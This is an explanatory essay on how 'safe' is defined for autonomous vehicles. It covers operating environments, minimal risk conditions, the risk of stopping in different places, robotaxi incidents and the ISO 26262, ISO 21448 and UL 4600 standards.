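# Defining "safe" for autonomous systems across the whole operating environment

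## What is being defined: hazards, risk and the operating environment

An autonomous system is a machine that makes decisions in operation without direct human control. Driverless taxis are the best-known kind, but some ships, drones, trains, farm machines and hospital robots are also autonomous. Engineers have long had definitions of "safe", but mostly for machines with a driver, pilot or operator, who dealt with whatever the designers had left out. Without that person, the definition has to cover more situations, such as an animal that nobody listed or a road marking that has worn off. It also has to account for the fact that stopping is harmless in a car park but can be deadly on a railway line.

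The term "autonomous" has no sharp boundary. The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions* describes autonomy as the capability to make decisions free from human control, so a kettle that switches itself off is merely automatic. York reserves "autonomous" mainly for machines that work in open environments, choose among a great many options and face real uncertainty about what is going on. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022), a UK professional network, declined to define the word, reasoning that people can usually recognise an autonomous system when they meet one.

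Many people now encounter driverless vehicles. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, says it runs about 4,000 of them and provides more than 500,000 paid trips a week, as reported in CityNews' *Waymo sets sights on Toronto as self-driving ride service eyes 2028 launch* (2026).

Volvo's trouble with kangaroos is an early example of how designers can overlook a hazard. The Swedish carmaker had designed its animal detection with moose in mind, since drivers in Sweden hit moose about 20 times a day. In 2015 Volvo sent a team to the Australian Capital Territory to film kangaroos by the roadside. After 18 months of study at a nature reserve there, it still had no reliable way to detect them, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017). Kangaroos are smaller than moose and move more erratically. Their hopping also made their distance hard to judge, because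 the cars used the ground as a reference point, as ITS International's *Kangaroos confusing autonomous vehicles* explained. David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, told the broadcaster ABC that in mid-air the animal "actually looks like it's further away", and then looks closer when it lands.

A simple model reproduces the error. A camera is mounted at height *h* above a flat road, and the software assumes that everything in view stands on that road. It calculates the distance to an animal by dividing *h* by the tangent of the angle from the horizon down to the animal's feet. If the feet are actually at height *a* above the road, and the true distance is *d*, the result is *d* × *h* / (*h* − *a*). For a camera at 1.4 metres and a kangaroo 30 metres away with its feet 0.7 metres up, the calculated distance is 60 metres. Volvo's system combined cameras with radar and was surely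 more elaborate, but the model shows how one harmless-looking assumption can double the estimated distance.

The case is old and involved prototypes, so it is not evidence of what cars can detect today. It is still instructive because Volvo knew that Australia has kangaroos. Its engineers seem not to have foreseen that hopping would disrupt the cars' distance estimates, a problem that adding "kangaroo" to a list of animals would not have fixed. Australia has yet to finish the national law that would allow driverless cars on its public roads, and in October 2026 Tesla was seeking permits for a trial in 2027, according to Information Age's *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027*.

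### The basic terms

Harm is injury or damage to people, such as a foot cut by a robot lawnmower. Some definitions also include harm to property, animals and the natural environment, so whether an injured hedgehog counts depends on the definition the manufacturer has adopted. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the mower's spinning blade. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. The blade is the same in every garden, but the risk is much greater where a toddler plays on the lawn. Running the mower at night lowers the risk to the toddler but raises it for the hedgehog, which is active then, so the definition of harm can change which schedule is safer.

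Definitions of "hazard" vary. York defines a hazard as a condition of a system that can develop into an accident through normal events and actions. By this definition, the hazard is a blade turning within someone's reach, so a blade in a locked shed is not a hazard.

The operating environment is everything around the system that can affect it or be affected by it, whether or not the designers described it. For a robotic lawnmower, this includes the grass, the slope, a hose left on the lawn and a neighbour's cat. The operational design domain (ODD) is the much narrower set of conditions for which the designers built the machine, perhaps dry grass inside a boundary wire on slopes of less than 20 degrees. The hose is part of the operating environment but probably not in the ODD. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle-engineering company, makes a similar distinction for automated vehicles between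 the design intent and the place where somebody actually deploys the vehicle.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. A robotic mower's safety case might include test results to support the claim that the blade stops when someone lifts the machine, and measurements to support the claim that a child's fingers cannot reach the blade from the side. Much of the argument depends on the garden, so it makes sense to call a machine safe only if we specify where it will be used. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid robot that may be physically the same in a factory and in a retirement home, although the hazards differ.

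### When nobody is on watch

The usual scale of automation for road vehicles comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering association wrote with the standards body ISO. The scale has six levels, 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human drives and must constantly supervise any help the system provides. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain (ODD). The person in the driver's seat need not watch the road, but must be ready to take over when the system requests it or when something has obviously failed.

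At Levels 4 and 5, nobody has to be ready to take over the driving. Anyone in the driver's seat, if the vehicle has one, is a passenger. The system itself must be able to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state for when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 system operates only within an ODD, while a Level 5 system has no such limit. The levels specify whether a person or the system does each driving task, but not how well it must be done.

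In one of SAE's examples, a Level 3 motorway system that needs clearly visible lane lines comes to a short stretch where they have faded. It keeps driving for a while by using other cues, such as a digital map or the path of the vehicle in front. Later the lines disappear for longer, and the system prompts the human to take over. A Level 4 vehicle on the same road can't rely on anyone aboard to take over.

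When a driverless vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, a person elsewhere may give it information or advice, which SAE calls remote assistance. For example, if a car stops for a large object in its lane, an assistant can look through the car's cameras, recognise an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. The assistant responds to particular events rather than keeping watch. The vehicle still does all of the driving, and it will not request help with a problem it has not detected.

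### What the driver supplied without being told

An invented example shows what goes missing. A minibus built for Level 4 driverless operation serves a village. It leaves the village car park, follows a farm road with faded markings, crosses a railway at a level crossing and joins a motorway. For the first year, the operator keeps a human driver at the wheel.

McDermid and colleagues observe that people are generally good at loosely defined tasks, such as driving from York to London, and "fill in" the necessary details on the way. For example, a bus driver on a farm road sees cows through a gap in the hedge and an open gate further along, and slows down before any animal is on the road. Where the centre line has worn away, she guesses its course from the verges and the position of an oncoming tractor. At a level crossing, the barriers are up and the lights are off, but traffic has backed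 up on the far side, so she waits short of the rails until there is room for the whole bus. She learned some of this in driving lessons, but none of it was in the bus's specification.

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) divide the driver's role into four jobs. The driver copes with an open world, where unforeseen things happen, and keeps the vehicle within its operating limits, for example by calling off a trip in thick fog. The driver also cooperates with other road users, including fire crews, and follows the law and ordinary ethics. Koopman and Widen point out that removing the driver turns all four jobs into requirements on the technical system.

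Even the apparently simple task of not stopping on the rails takes judgement. In Austin, Texas, a video showed a Waymo car stopping near the tracks as a train approached. According to CBS News' *Waymo launches pothole data-sharing program in Austin*, Waymo said the car made a controlled stop more than 2.5 metres before the tracks, after the crossing lights came on. The company still acknowledged the concern and temporarily restricted travel over similar crossings while it reviewed the incident.

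Human drivers do not always do these four jobs well. The World Economic Forum put Australia's kangaroo collisions at 20,000 a year, and Just Auto's *Saving Skippy* put them at close to 16,000. Human drivers must account for nearly all of them. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that people make every kind of mistake they list for robotaxis. But because the jobs were the driver's responsibility, however well she did them, engineers could leave them out when they defined safety for the vehicle.

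Safety standards could define safety around the machine. Their exact wording differs, but the common method was to identify hazards one by one, reduce the risk from each to an acceptable level, and limit the claim of safety to a stated environment. Somebody else then had to keep the machine inside that environment. Koopman and Widen's example is a pilot, who is supposed to avoid flying in extreme conditions.

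An older way to run vehicles without a driver is to control their surroundings. McDermid and colleagues cite the Docklands Light Railway in London, where physical barriers restrict people's access to the tracks and a signalling system governs the movement of trains. The description of the railway's environment stays roughly true because its operators enforce it. Nobody can do that for a whole public road network, and once the minibus loses its driver, no one aboard can make up for gaps in the description.

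### Something present, something absent

The description of an environment can be wrong in two ways. An unexpected hazard is a danger that the description left out, or that appears where or when nobody expected it, such as a cow on the farm road. A missing expected feature is something the system relies on, such as the centre line, that is absent, worn, hidden, switched off or contradicted. The Australian reports of 2017 contained both. The headlines were about kangaroos, but Just Auto noted that Rita Excell, who ran the Australian Driverless Vehicle Initiative, had also pointed to the country's many unsealed roads and unmarked highways. SAE's definition of an ODD allows for both, since it covers the "requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics".

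Unexpected objects and missing ones call for different kinds of detection. A cow reflects light and radar waves, so a vehicle may detect an obstruction and brake even if its software cannot classify the animal. A missing line gives the sensors nothing to detect, so the software can register its absence only by checking the road against an expectation, such as a map that records a line at that spot. Without such an expectation, an empty result from the line detector could mean that the road never had markings, that it has lost them, or that the camera is dirty.

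They also tend to arise at different speeds. The cow is there for ten minutes, while the paint fades over years. A description that was accurate on the first day of service can therefore become false even though nobody has changed the vehicle, so the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* requires the definition to be correct and to remain correct throughout the system's operational life. Some cases belong to both kinds. Snow on the farm road, for example, is an unexpected presence that also hides the line.

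Simon Burton, then at Bosch, argued in the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020) that designers cannot fully specify an automated vehicle's environment in advance, partly because it is so complex and partly because it keeps changing. Some situations cannot be predicted by anyone, he wrote, and people may know about other phenomena without realising that they affect the vehicle. The kangaroo's hop seems to be one of those known phenomena. Engineers call this kind of circumstance a triggering condition, meaning something in the environment that turns a design weakness into hazardous behaviour. The hop would not be a triggering condition for a system that measures distance in some other way.

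### The question for the minibus

After a year, the operator takes the driver off the minibus. The operator could keep calling the service safe by narrowing its operational design domain (ODD) to roads with legible markings and no loose livestock. The claim "safe within its ODD" might then be true, but it would not cover the farm road when an open gate lets livestock onto it. The operator cannot drop that road, because it is the way out of the village. The operator could instead promise that the minibus will stop whenever something is wrong. That would work in the car park, but stopping on the rails would be dangerous.

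One objective the Safety-Critical Systems Club sets for developers is that "Acceptably safe behaviour for the platform is defined", where the platform is roughly the whole vehicle. For this vehicle, the definition of "safe" must hold over the whole route, from the parking bay to the motorway, including on days when the road does not match its description.

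## A stationary vehicle: safe in a parking bay, unsafe on a motorway or level crossing

Suppose the driverless minibus stops because something is wrong, and nobody can move it for 15 minutes. It could be in a bay in the village car park, in a live lane of the motorway (one that traffic is using) or across the rails at the level crossing. In all three places it is motionless with its brakes on and its hazard lights flashing, but the danger to its passengers is very different.

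### Fifteen minutes in three places

Suppose the minibus stops for 15 minutes on the motorway, where 20 vehicles a minute approach in its lane. If each of those 300 vehicles has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing to avoid it, the probability of at least one collision is 1 − 0.99999^300, or about 0.3%. In the car park, one vehicle a minute passes at walking pace. With the same stop time and chance of error per vehicle, the probability is about 0.015%, and a collision would probably cause a dent.

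At the level crossing, six trains an hour arrive at random times and nobody has warned their drivers. A train cannot steer around the minibus and needs a long distance to stop, so the calculation counts every arrival as a collision. On average 1.5 trains arrive in 15 minutes, so the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78%. If the trains ran exactly ten minutes apart, at least one would be certain to arrive in that time. On these figures, the minibus is as likely to be hit in less than two seconds on the rails as in the whole 15 minutes on the motorway.

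The risk depends on the time as well as the place. After the last train of the evening, the minibus could stand on the crossing until morning without being hit. On the motorway at 3 a.m. there might be only two vehicles a minute, which would cut the risk to a tenth, but darkness would cancel that reduction if it made drivers ten times as likely to miss a stationary vehicle. The risk also depends on whether other people know the minibus has stopped. If a signaller holds the trains as soon as it stops, the 78% falls to almost nothing, even with the minibus still on the crossing.

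Official statistics mostly count casualties per year or per mile, so they cannot confirm a probability per stop, but they do show that the risk depends on where a vehicle stops. Some motorways in England have "all-lane running", where the former hard shoulder is a permanent traffic lane. According to The Independent, crashes involving a stopped vehicle killed or seriously injured an average of nine people a year on those roads between 2016 and 2020, or 0.19 per hundred million vehicle miles. *Smart motorways stocktake*, a 2023 progress report from National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways, confirmed that moving vehicles are more likely to hit stopped ones on these roads than on conventional motorways. Collisions involving only moving vehicles are less likely there, and the newer designs still did better overall on deaths and serious injuries. Removing a place to stop can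 therefore make stopping more dangerous even if the road as a whole is no more dangerous.

Technology can reduce how long a stopped vehicle goes unnoticed. In tests at 25 sites in 2025, roadside equipment detected 85% of stopped vehicles and took an average of 16.2 seconds to raise an alert, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026). At 20 vehicles a minute, about five would have reached the minibus before the alert. On one stretch of the M1, the equipment detected only 76% and took 25.1 seconds, so the danger of stopping in a live lane varies even within the same motorway network. The regulator does not expect firm conclusions before 2028 on whether National Highways' safety programme has made live-lane stops rarer or shorter.

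An alert only helps if the following traffic responds to it. Control-room staff can close a lane by showing a red X above it. Burton, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving*, noted that the rules then being prepared for automated lane-keeping systems did not cover the red X or require a vehicle to be able to change lanes. Under such rules, an automated car could legally be unable to leave a closed lane. The 1 in 100,000 figure in the example therefore depends partly on how other vehicles respond.

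Fifteen minutes is also a plausible assumption. National Highways lists ten minutes as the average time its traffic officers take to arrive, and recovery crews do not work in a live lane until officers or the police have closed the lane or towed the vehicle away.

*Level crossings*, from the British rail industry's safety body, RSSB, counts about 5,500 crossings in Great Britain and six collisions between trains and road vehicles in 2024/25. That is very few collisions for so many crossings, but it is consistent with the 78%, which applies only once a vehicle is stuck on the rails and no train has been warned. Drivers rarely end up in that situation. Some collisions are only narrowly avoided, though, and near misses with road vehicles rose by around 13% that year.

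### What "minimal risk" commits anyone to

A driverless vehicle that ends a trip early is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition. In SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the six levels of driving automation, the stated purpose of this stopped state is "to reduce the risk of a crash".

The definition is weaker than the name suggests, because it requires only that risk be reduced, not that it be as low as possible, and the result may still be well short of safe. Under a note to the definition, the vehicle may stop in its current path, leave the traffic lanes or drive back to its depot, depending on what has failed and on the conditions at the time. In one of the accompanying examples, a driverless system built for fast roads leaves the active lanes before it stops, but the definition does not require this.

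The requirement to stop is fairly recent. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) quotes an earlier SAE wording that referred only to "a condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, also specifies a stop, but with the broader aim of reducing the risk of a collision "or other loss", which could include harm from a delayed ambulance.

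BSI calls the action that leads to this state a minimal risk manoeuvre, and SAE calls it the fallback. If the driving system is completely incapacitated, another vehicle function brings the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path, but SAE does not count this as a fallback or the result as a minimal risk condition. The manoeuvre depends on the setting. Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk manoeuvre*, an entry in a European glossary, contrasts a car at full speed on a highway with a slow shuttle in a town. An international standard on these manoeuvres, summarised in ASN's *Systèmes de transport intelligents*, sets minimum requirements for the two simplest types, a stop in a straight line and a stop within the lane, neither of which is designed to take the vehicle to the roadside.

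A vehicle in a minimal risk condition may be safe, or it may only have reached the least bad option open to it. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argued that the SAE definition mixes up two ideas, and proposed a term for each. The "attainable" minimal risk condition is the best state the vehicle can reach given everything that limits it, including faults in its driving system. The "expected" minimal risk condition is the state a properly working driving system would reach in the same vehicle and surroundings.

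Three cases show the difference between the stop a vehicle can attain and the stop expected of it. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driving system could get the vehicle to the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both attainable and expected. The same is true if a blizzard suddenly blocks a narrow road. But suppose a collision with a deer destroys the sensors the vehicle needs to check whether its way to the shoulder is clear. A stop in the lane may then be the best it can manage, but the driving system has still failed, because the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder.

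According to the Stanford argument, Level 4 loses its meaning without such a floor. Level 4 systems can reach a minimal risk condition without human help. If that condition is whatever state a system can reach, then every system that can brake to a halt qualifies, however badly designed. One difficulty, which the proposal's author concedes, is that someone has to decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins, and it is unclear on which side a brake actuator falls.

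The proposal also does not guarantee safety. If the minibus's driveshaft breaks on a level crossing, even the best possible driving system could only stop on the rails. That meets the "expected" condition, but a train is still likely to hit the bus. The condition is a good test of whether the driving system did its job, but a poor test of whether the passengers are out of danger. The useful decision for them was the earlier one about whether to wait for a clear exit before crossing.

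The industry has begun to distinguish between kinds of stop. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (December 2025) offers a taxonomy of stopped conditions for driverless vehicles.

### Somewhere better to stop

Car makers needed little of this vocabulary while there was a driver. The Transport Systems Catapult's *Taxonomy of Scenarios for Automated Driving* (2017), written for the British government, describes the usual "safe condition" for a faulty component as powering down and relying on the driver to manage the situation. But for an automated motorway feature whose driver might be asleep, the Catapult said the system had to be able to stop the vehicle, whatever happened, where it would endanger no road user.

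Taken literally, that would rule out nearly every stop on a public road. BSI (2023) uses a less demanding term, "place of relative safety", for a location that puts "an effective safety clearance" between the vehicle, its occupants or its freight and the hazards around it. Side roads, service areas, lay-bys, hard shoulders and emergency refuge areas can qualify. BSI adds that their safety varies with the road and the traffic, and that someone may have to assess which is safest at a given moment. It also says that a minimal risk manoeuvre should aim to end in such a place if possible.

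The motorway evidence suggests that "relative" is the right word. A hard shoulder is on BSI's list, yet National Highways says that one in 20 motorway deaths happens on one. It had recorded no deaths in emergency areas, which give a stopped vehicle more clearance because they are wider than a hard shoulder and set back from the traffic. Far more vehicles may stop on hard shoulders, so the two figures do not give a clean comparison of risk per stop.

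Designers also need to know how far apart these areas are on a given road to decide how much redundancy a vehicle needs. National Highways' standard for new schemes puts places to stop in an emergency three-quarters of a mile apart where feasible, and at most a mile apart. A minibus that has just passed one may have to keep going for up to a mile, which takes one minute at 60 miles an hour and four minutes at 15. If its backup battery or spare computer lasts for only 30 seconds, it could stop in a live lane, depending on where the fault occurred.

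BSI's March 2022 definition required a location "that minimizes hazards to other users". The April 2023 version dropped those words, which leaves a gap because the remaining wording protects only the vehicle and whatever is inside it. A minibus parked across the doors of a fire station could be well clear of passing traffic, but the earlier wording would have ruled out that location.

### States from which nothing need go wrong

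Safety can also be defined by what the vehicle can still do next. In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek and Althoff point out that ordinary motion-planning software checks that a planned path is free of collisions for a few seconds ahead, but the path may end in a state from which a crash is unavoidable.

The vehicle's state consists of its position and speed. The set *F*(*t*) contains the collision-free states at time *t*, in which the vehicle touches nothing that might be there, given how other road users could move. The invariably safe set *S*(*t*) contains only those states in *F*(*t*) from which the vehicle can be controlled to stay collision-free indefinitely. Put another way, a state is safe if a collision-free path leads from it to another safe state.

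To avoid a circular definition, Pek and Althoff start with one state that they treat as safe from the outset, a standstill behind another stopped vehicle. They then work backwards in small time steps to collect all the states from which the vehicle can reach that standstill without a collision. Computing the exact set takes too long while driving, so they calculate a smaller set inside it, using the distance needed to brake or swerve. This approximation is cautious because it may reject a safe state but will not accept an unsafe one.

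One of the paper's examples shows the benefit. A car planning to overtake can choose between two paths, both collision-free for the 3.5 seconds the plan covers. The first ends with the car moving at 10.3 metres a second, and the second ends at 11.1, a little further along the road. The stopping distances can be calculated from the paper's braking and reaction figures. If the vehicle ahead has braked hard, the car has about 11.3 metres on the slower path and needs 9.7 to stop. On the faster path it has about 8.6 metres and needs 11, so only the slower path ends in an invariably safe state.

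This is a better idea of safety than "stopped" because it accounts for position and time. Suppose the minibus is standing on the rails with an open road ahead and the next train five minutes away. By the general definition, its state is safe because it can drive off, but would be unsafe if its motor were dead. However, Pek and Althoff leave out hardware faults, assuming the vehicle has enough redundancy to cope with them. Faults are one of the main reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, so the method is least informative about some of the stops that matter here.

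Pek and Althoff's treatment of a stationary vehicle is more troubling. They argue, roughly, that a standstill is safe because the vehicle is touching nothing now and can keep its speed at zero, so it will continue to touch nothing. That holds only if nobody drives into it. They rely on traffic rules to exclude this, and say openly that if another vehicle crashes into the tail of a queue, the self-driving vehicle "would not be accountable".

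This assumption does little harm in the parking bay, but on the motorway it excludes all the risk in the example, because the 0.3% consists entirely of drivers who should have avoided the minibus and didn't. The method would count a stop at the end of a motorway queue as safe however long it lasted. It establishes that the minibus would not be to blame for a collision, which is useful to know, but its passengers could still be hurt in one.

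It is reasonable for a planner to assume some good behaviour from other road users. Anyone can ram a parked car, so if the calculation allowed for every possible misdeed, no state on a public road would be safe and the software would have no safe state to plan for. But a complete definition of safety also needs a second calculation, still missing, of how often that assumption fails in a given place.

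A train on the level crossing breaks no rule. The general definition can handle this case if the software's predictions include trains, because the rails will be occupied when the next one arrives. But a minibus that stops behind a queue of cars with its back end over the rails satisfies the standstill rule, unless somebody has marked the crossing as a place where standing is forbidden. Pek and Althoff restrict standing to an "allowed area" of the lane, so a designer could exclude the crossing. That information would have to come from a map or a sign, because the minibus can't infer it from the stopped cars ahead.

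### What happened when robotaxis stopped

Many of the early cases occurred in San Francisco. In June 2022, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in the middle of a street and blocked it for a couple of hours, until employees moved them by hand. That September, another stopped on streetcar tracks, and about 140 passengers on the N line waited seven minutes for an employee to arrive and move it. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, recount both incidents and conclude that simply stopping is not always the safest way for a system to fail.

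Nobody was hurt on the streetcar line, but at the illustrative crossing, with six unwarned trains an hour, a train would arrive during a seven-minute stop about half the time. A few metres can matter as much as the type of track. By Waymo's account, its car in Austin stopped short of the rails; one car length further on, it could have been on them.

Koopman and Widen cite at least 55 reports from San Francisco's emergency responders of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. No report definitively showed that anyone was harmed as a result, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because it is hard to prove that a patient would have lived if the ambulance had come two minutes sooner. Eleven of the 74 incidents happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with one of the highest rates of emergency calls in the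 country. A stopped robotaxi is more likely to delay a fire engine there than in a quieter district.

Robotaxis have also stopped in groups. In August 2023 a line of Cruise cars came to a standstill in the North Beach district because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the mobile phone network, according to an explanation cited by Koopman and Widen. The cars may have reacted as their designers intended, since a vehicle that depends on a remote link is supposed to begin its minimal risk manoeuvre when the link becomes too poor, as the Connected Automated Driving glossary explains for remotely operated vehicles.

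Analysing one vehicle at a time misses the risk from stops like these. Suppose 50 robotaxis work in a district and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in any given hour. If the causes are independent, two or more will stop in the same hour about 0.12% of the time, and all 50 will almost never stop together. If the cause is a shared network that fails in one hour out of 1,000, all 50 will stop in that hour. Each car has the same calculated risk in both cases, but only the shared failure blocks the district's streets. Koopman and Widen ask what would happen after an earthquake, when phones and traffic lights could fail just as fire engines set out.

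Moving a stopped vehicle out of the way automatically can be dangerous, although all of these cases seem to support moving it. In the worst of the San Francisco incidents, in October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, struck her and stopped. It then lost track of her and pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath.

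Cruise's car was pulling over to the kerb, which almost any ranking of stopping places would put above the middle of the lane, but on this occasion staying in the lane would have been much safer. The company presented the accident as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. Koopman and Widen reject that, arguing that no vehicle should move after hitting someone until it has established where the person is. Their argument is stronger because, although the first collision was unusual, it is not unusual for a person to end up under or beside the car that struck them.

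### Stopping when unsure

The case for stopping when in doubt is strong on a city street. A stationary vehicle has no kinetic energy of its own, so it cannot run anyone down. Stopping needs less information than any other manoeuvre, which suits a system that has just detected that its information is inadequate. It also gives a remote assistant time to look through the cameras. Most people would want the car to stop rather than drive on towards something its software cannot interpret, and a few blocked streets might be an acceptable consequence.

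Koopman and Widen reply that such a vehicle is safe only in a narrow sense. It avoids hitting things but creates problems for others, such as the streetcar passengers or someone waiting for an ambulance. A company that measures safety by its own crashes will not count these problems, and so has too little reason to reduce them.

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether a stopped vehicle should move, which depends on where it is. Moving is worthwhile if the risk on the way plus the risk at the new stopping place is less than the risk of staying put. With the illustrative figures, and treating all collisions as equally bad, the minibus should leave the motorway lane for a bay if the chance of a collision on the way is below about 0.285%. On the rails, it should move if that chance is below about 78%. If a pedestrian may be under the wheels, moving is so likely to cause harm that the minibus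 should stay where it is, unless it is also on the rails.

The developers can reasonably object that the vehicle would have to estimate the risk of moving with the same sensors and software whose uncertainty made it stop. The Cruise car evidently got that estimate wrong. But the risk of standing still can be estimated before the first trip, because rails, live lanes and fire station exits are on maps and designers can work out how bad it is to stop on each of them. An engineer could therefore set a much higher threshold for stopping the minibus at the crossing than in the village, without giving it any new ability to interpret its surroundings.

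Maps do not show where fire engines are at a given moment, so Koopman and Widen propose that designers impose fixed constraints on behaviour. They suggest, for example, that a vehicle should pull out of the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk its software calculates, and that it should keep out of a street where a robotaxi is already stuck. Such rules are easier to check than a risk estimate, but they can conflict. For example, after the Cruise car struck the pedestrian, a fire engine would have been on its way to her, and a vehicle that cleared the lane for it would have dragged her again.

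## Safe as acceptable risk: the definitions in engineering standards

Most engineering standards define "safe" by how much risk remains after the design work is done. No vehicle can be free of risk, so a definition has to specify which risks count and how much risk is acceptable. The main standards for automated road vehicles, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600, differ on both points, so the same accident can be a safety failure under one standard and outside the scope of another.

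### ISO 26262: something has to malfunction

ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems in production road vehicles, with or without a driver. It defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk", and Koopman and Widen set out the further definitions this phrase depends on. A risk is unreasonable if it is "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Risk is again probability combined with severity, and only injury or damage to people counts as harm.

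ISO 26262 narrows its definition of safety through the term "hazard", which covers only potential sources of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Malfunctioning behaviour means a failure or behaviour that departs from the design intent. A hazard combined with an operational situation makes a "hazardous event", which is how the standard accounts for place. If the minibus's motor cuts out, the hazard is the same in the village car park and on the level crossing, but engineers rate the two hazardous events separately.

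They rate each event on its severity, how often the vehicle is in that situation, and controllability, which is roughly whether the people involved can still avoid the harm. A driver whose motor cuts out may be able to steer to the side of the road, but passengers in a driverless minibus can do nothing. Koopman and Widen call controllability "potentially problematic" for uncrewed vehicles.

Manufacturers usually deal with hazards one by one, and ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the risks. Suppose a vehicle has 400 unrelated hazards, each expected to injure someone once in 100 million hours of driving. Each one looks negligible, but together they would injure someone every 250,000 hours on average, or every 25 days in a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day.

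It can also be unclear what the standard applies to. Ward (2025), in *Evolution of Functional Safety*, recalls that the standard's writers had separate systems such as braking or steering in mind when they used the word "item". Newer vehicles run many functions on a few central computers, so he asks what the item is now. The choice matters on the level crossing, because if the item is only the brakes, a stop on the rails shows that it works. Koopman and Widen take the item to be the whole autonomous vehicle with its support infrastructure, but acknowledge that the standard allows other readings.

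### ISO 21448: nothing has to break

ISO 21448 uses the same definitions of safety and risk but covers a different source of danger. It defines the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency may be a gap in the specification, where the designers never stated what the vehicle should do, or a limit on performance. For example, some radar pulses produce no return, and a parked van can hide a child from every camera.

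The kangaroo's hop that confused Volvo's prototypes seems to have been a triggering condition for this kind of insufficiency, since nobody reported anything broken in the cars.

The two ISO standards are meant to work together. ISO's draft revision of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* excludes faults that ISO 26262 already covers. It also excludes cybersecurity threats and direct dangers of the equipment, such as eye damage from a laser sensor. Criticising ISO 26262 for missing a hazard that the other standard is meant to cover is therefore unfair.

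Developers who follow ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, change the design or restrict where the vehicle operates, and then argue that the remaining unknown conditions are rare enough. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, point out that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for what counts as rare enough, and that some unknown conditions will inevitably remain in complex systems.

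They would add a third kind of failure to component faults and functional insufficiencies. A "systemic failure" comes from interactions among a system's components, or between the system and its environment, and its causes can include a poor management decision or weak regulation. In their terms, the existing standards aim at robustness, the ability to cope with foreseen events. They also want resilience, the ability to absorb unforeseen events.

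### UL 4600: the developer's safety case sets the limit

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It defines a vehicle as safe if the risk remaining after mitigation is acceptable for the vehicle as a whole, "as defined by the safety case". The standard strongly recommends summing the risks, which would expose the problem of the 400 small hazards.

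UL 4600 also replaces "harm" with the broader term "loss", a substantive adverse outcome that can be damage to property or the environment, or the injury or death of an animal or a person.

Developers write their own safety cases, so a company can choose what "safe" will mean for its vehicle and then show that the vehicle meets that definition. UL 4600 counters this with long lists of topics to consider, including unusual features of the environment, but Koopman and Widen still see "latitude" for developers. A safety case also covers only "a given application in a given environment", a phrase from the British defence standard 00-56.

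The revisions under way leave these boundaries largely unchanged. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, part of the draft third edition of ISO 26262, has a 12-week ballot opening on 14 October 2026. It still covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, and it excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong. A draft of the software volume, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, is also out for comment. Ward expected the third edition to be published around the end of 2027.

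The first edition of ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is still the current one. Its revision was still a working draft in July 2026, and the draft scope includes the same two kinds of functional insufficiency. The third edition of UL 4600 added driverless lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

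### A cow in the road

Suppose a cow stands on the farm road. The minibus's cameras and radar both detect it and measure its position correctly, but the software has no rule for large animals and leaves the cow out of its planning. The minibus hits the cow, and a passenger breaks a wrist. Koopman and Widen describe a similar real crash, in which a robotaxi following an articulated bus detected both halves, disregarded the back half in favour of the front, and drove into the bus.

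Whether hitting the cow counts as a safety failure under ISO 26262 depends on the wording of the design intent. If the intent was to avoid cars, cyclists and pedestrians, the minibus behaved as designed and there was no malfunction. If the intent was to avoid anything large enough to injure the passengers, the collision departed from it and arguably does count. The standard's exclusion of nominal performance favours the narrower reading. Under that reading, awkwardly, a company can have fewer safety failures by setting less ambitious design goals.

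The case is much easier to classify under ISO 21448. The missing rule is a gap in the specification, the cow is the triggering condition and the broken wrist is the harm. A single collision does not make the minibus unsafe, because the test is whether the remaining risk is unreasonable. If the minibus makes 20 trips a day and meets a loose cow on one trip in 2,000, it will meet one about every 100 days. If one encounter in ten injures somebody, there will be an injury about every 1,000 days, or a little under three years. The standard does not specify whether that rate is acceptable.

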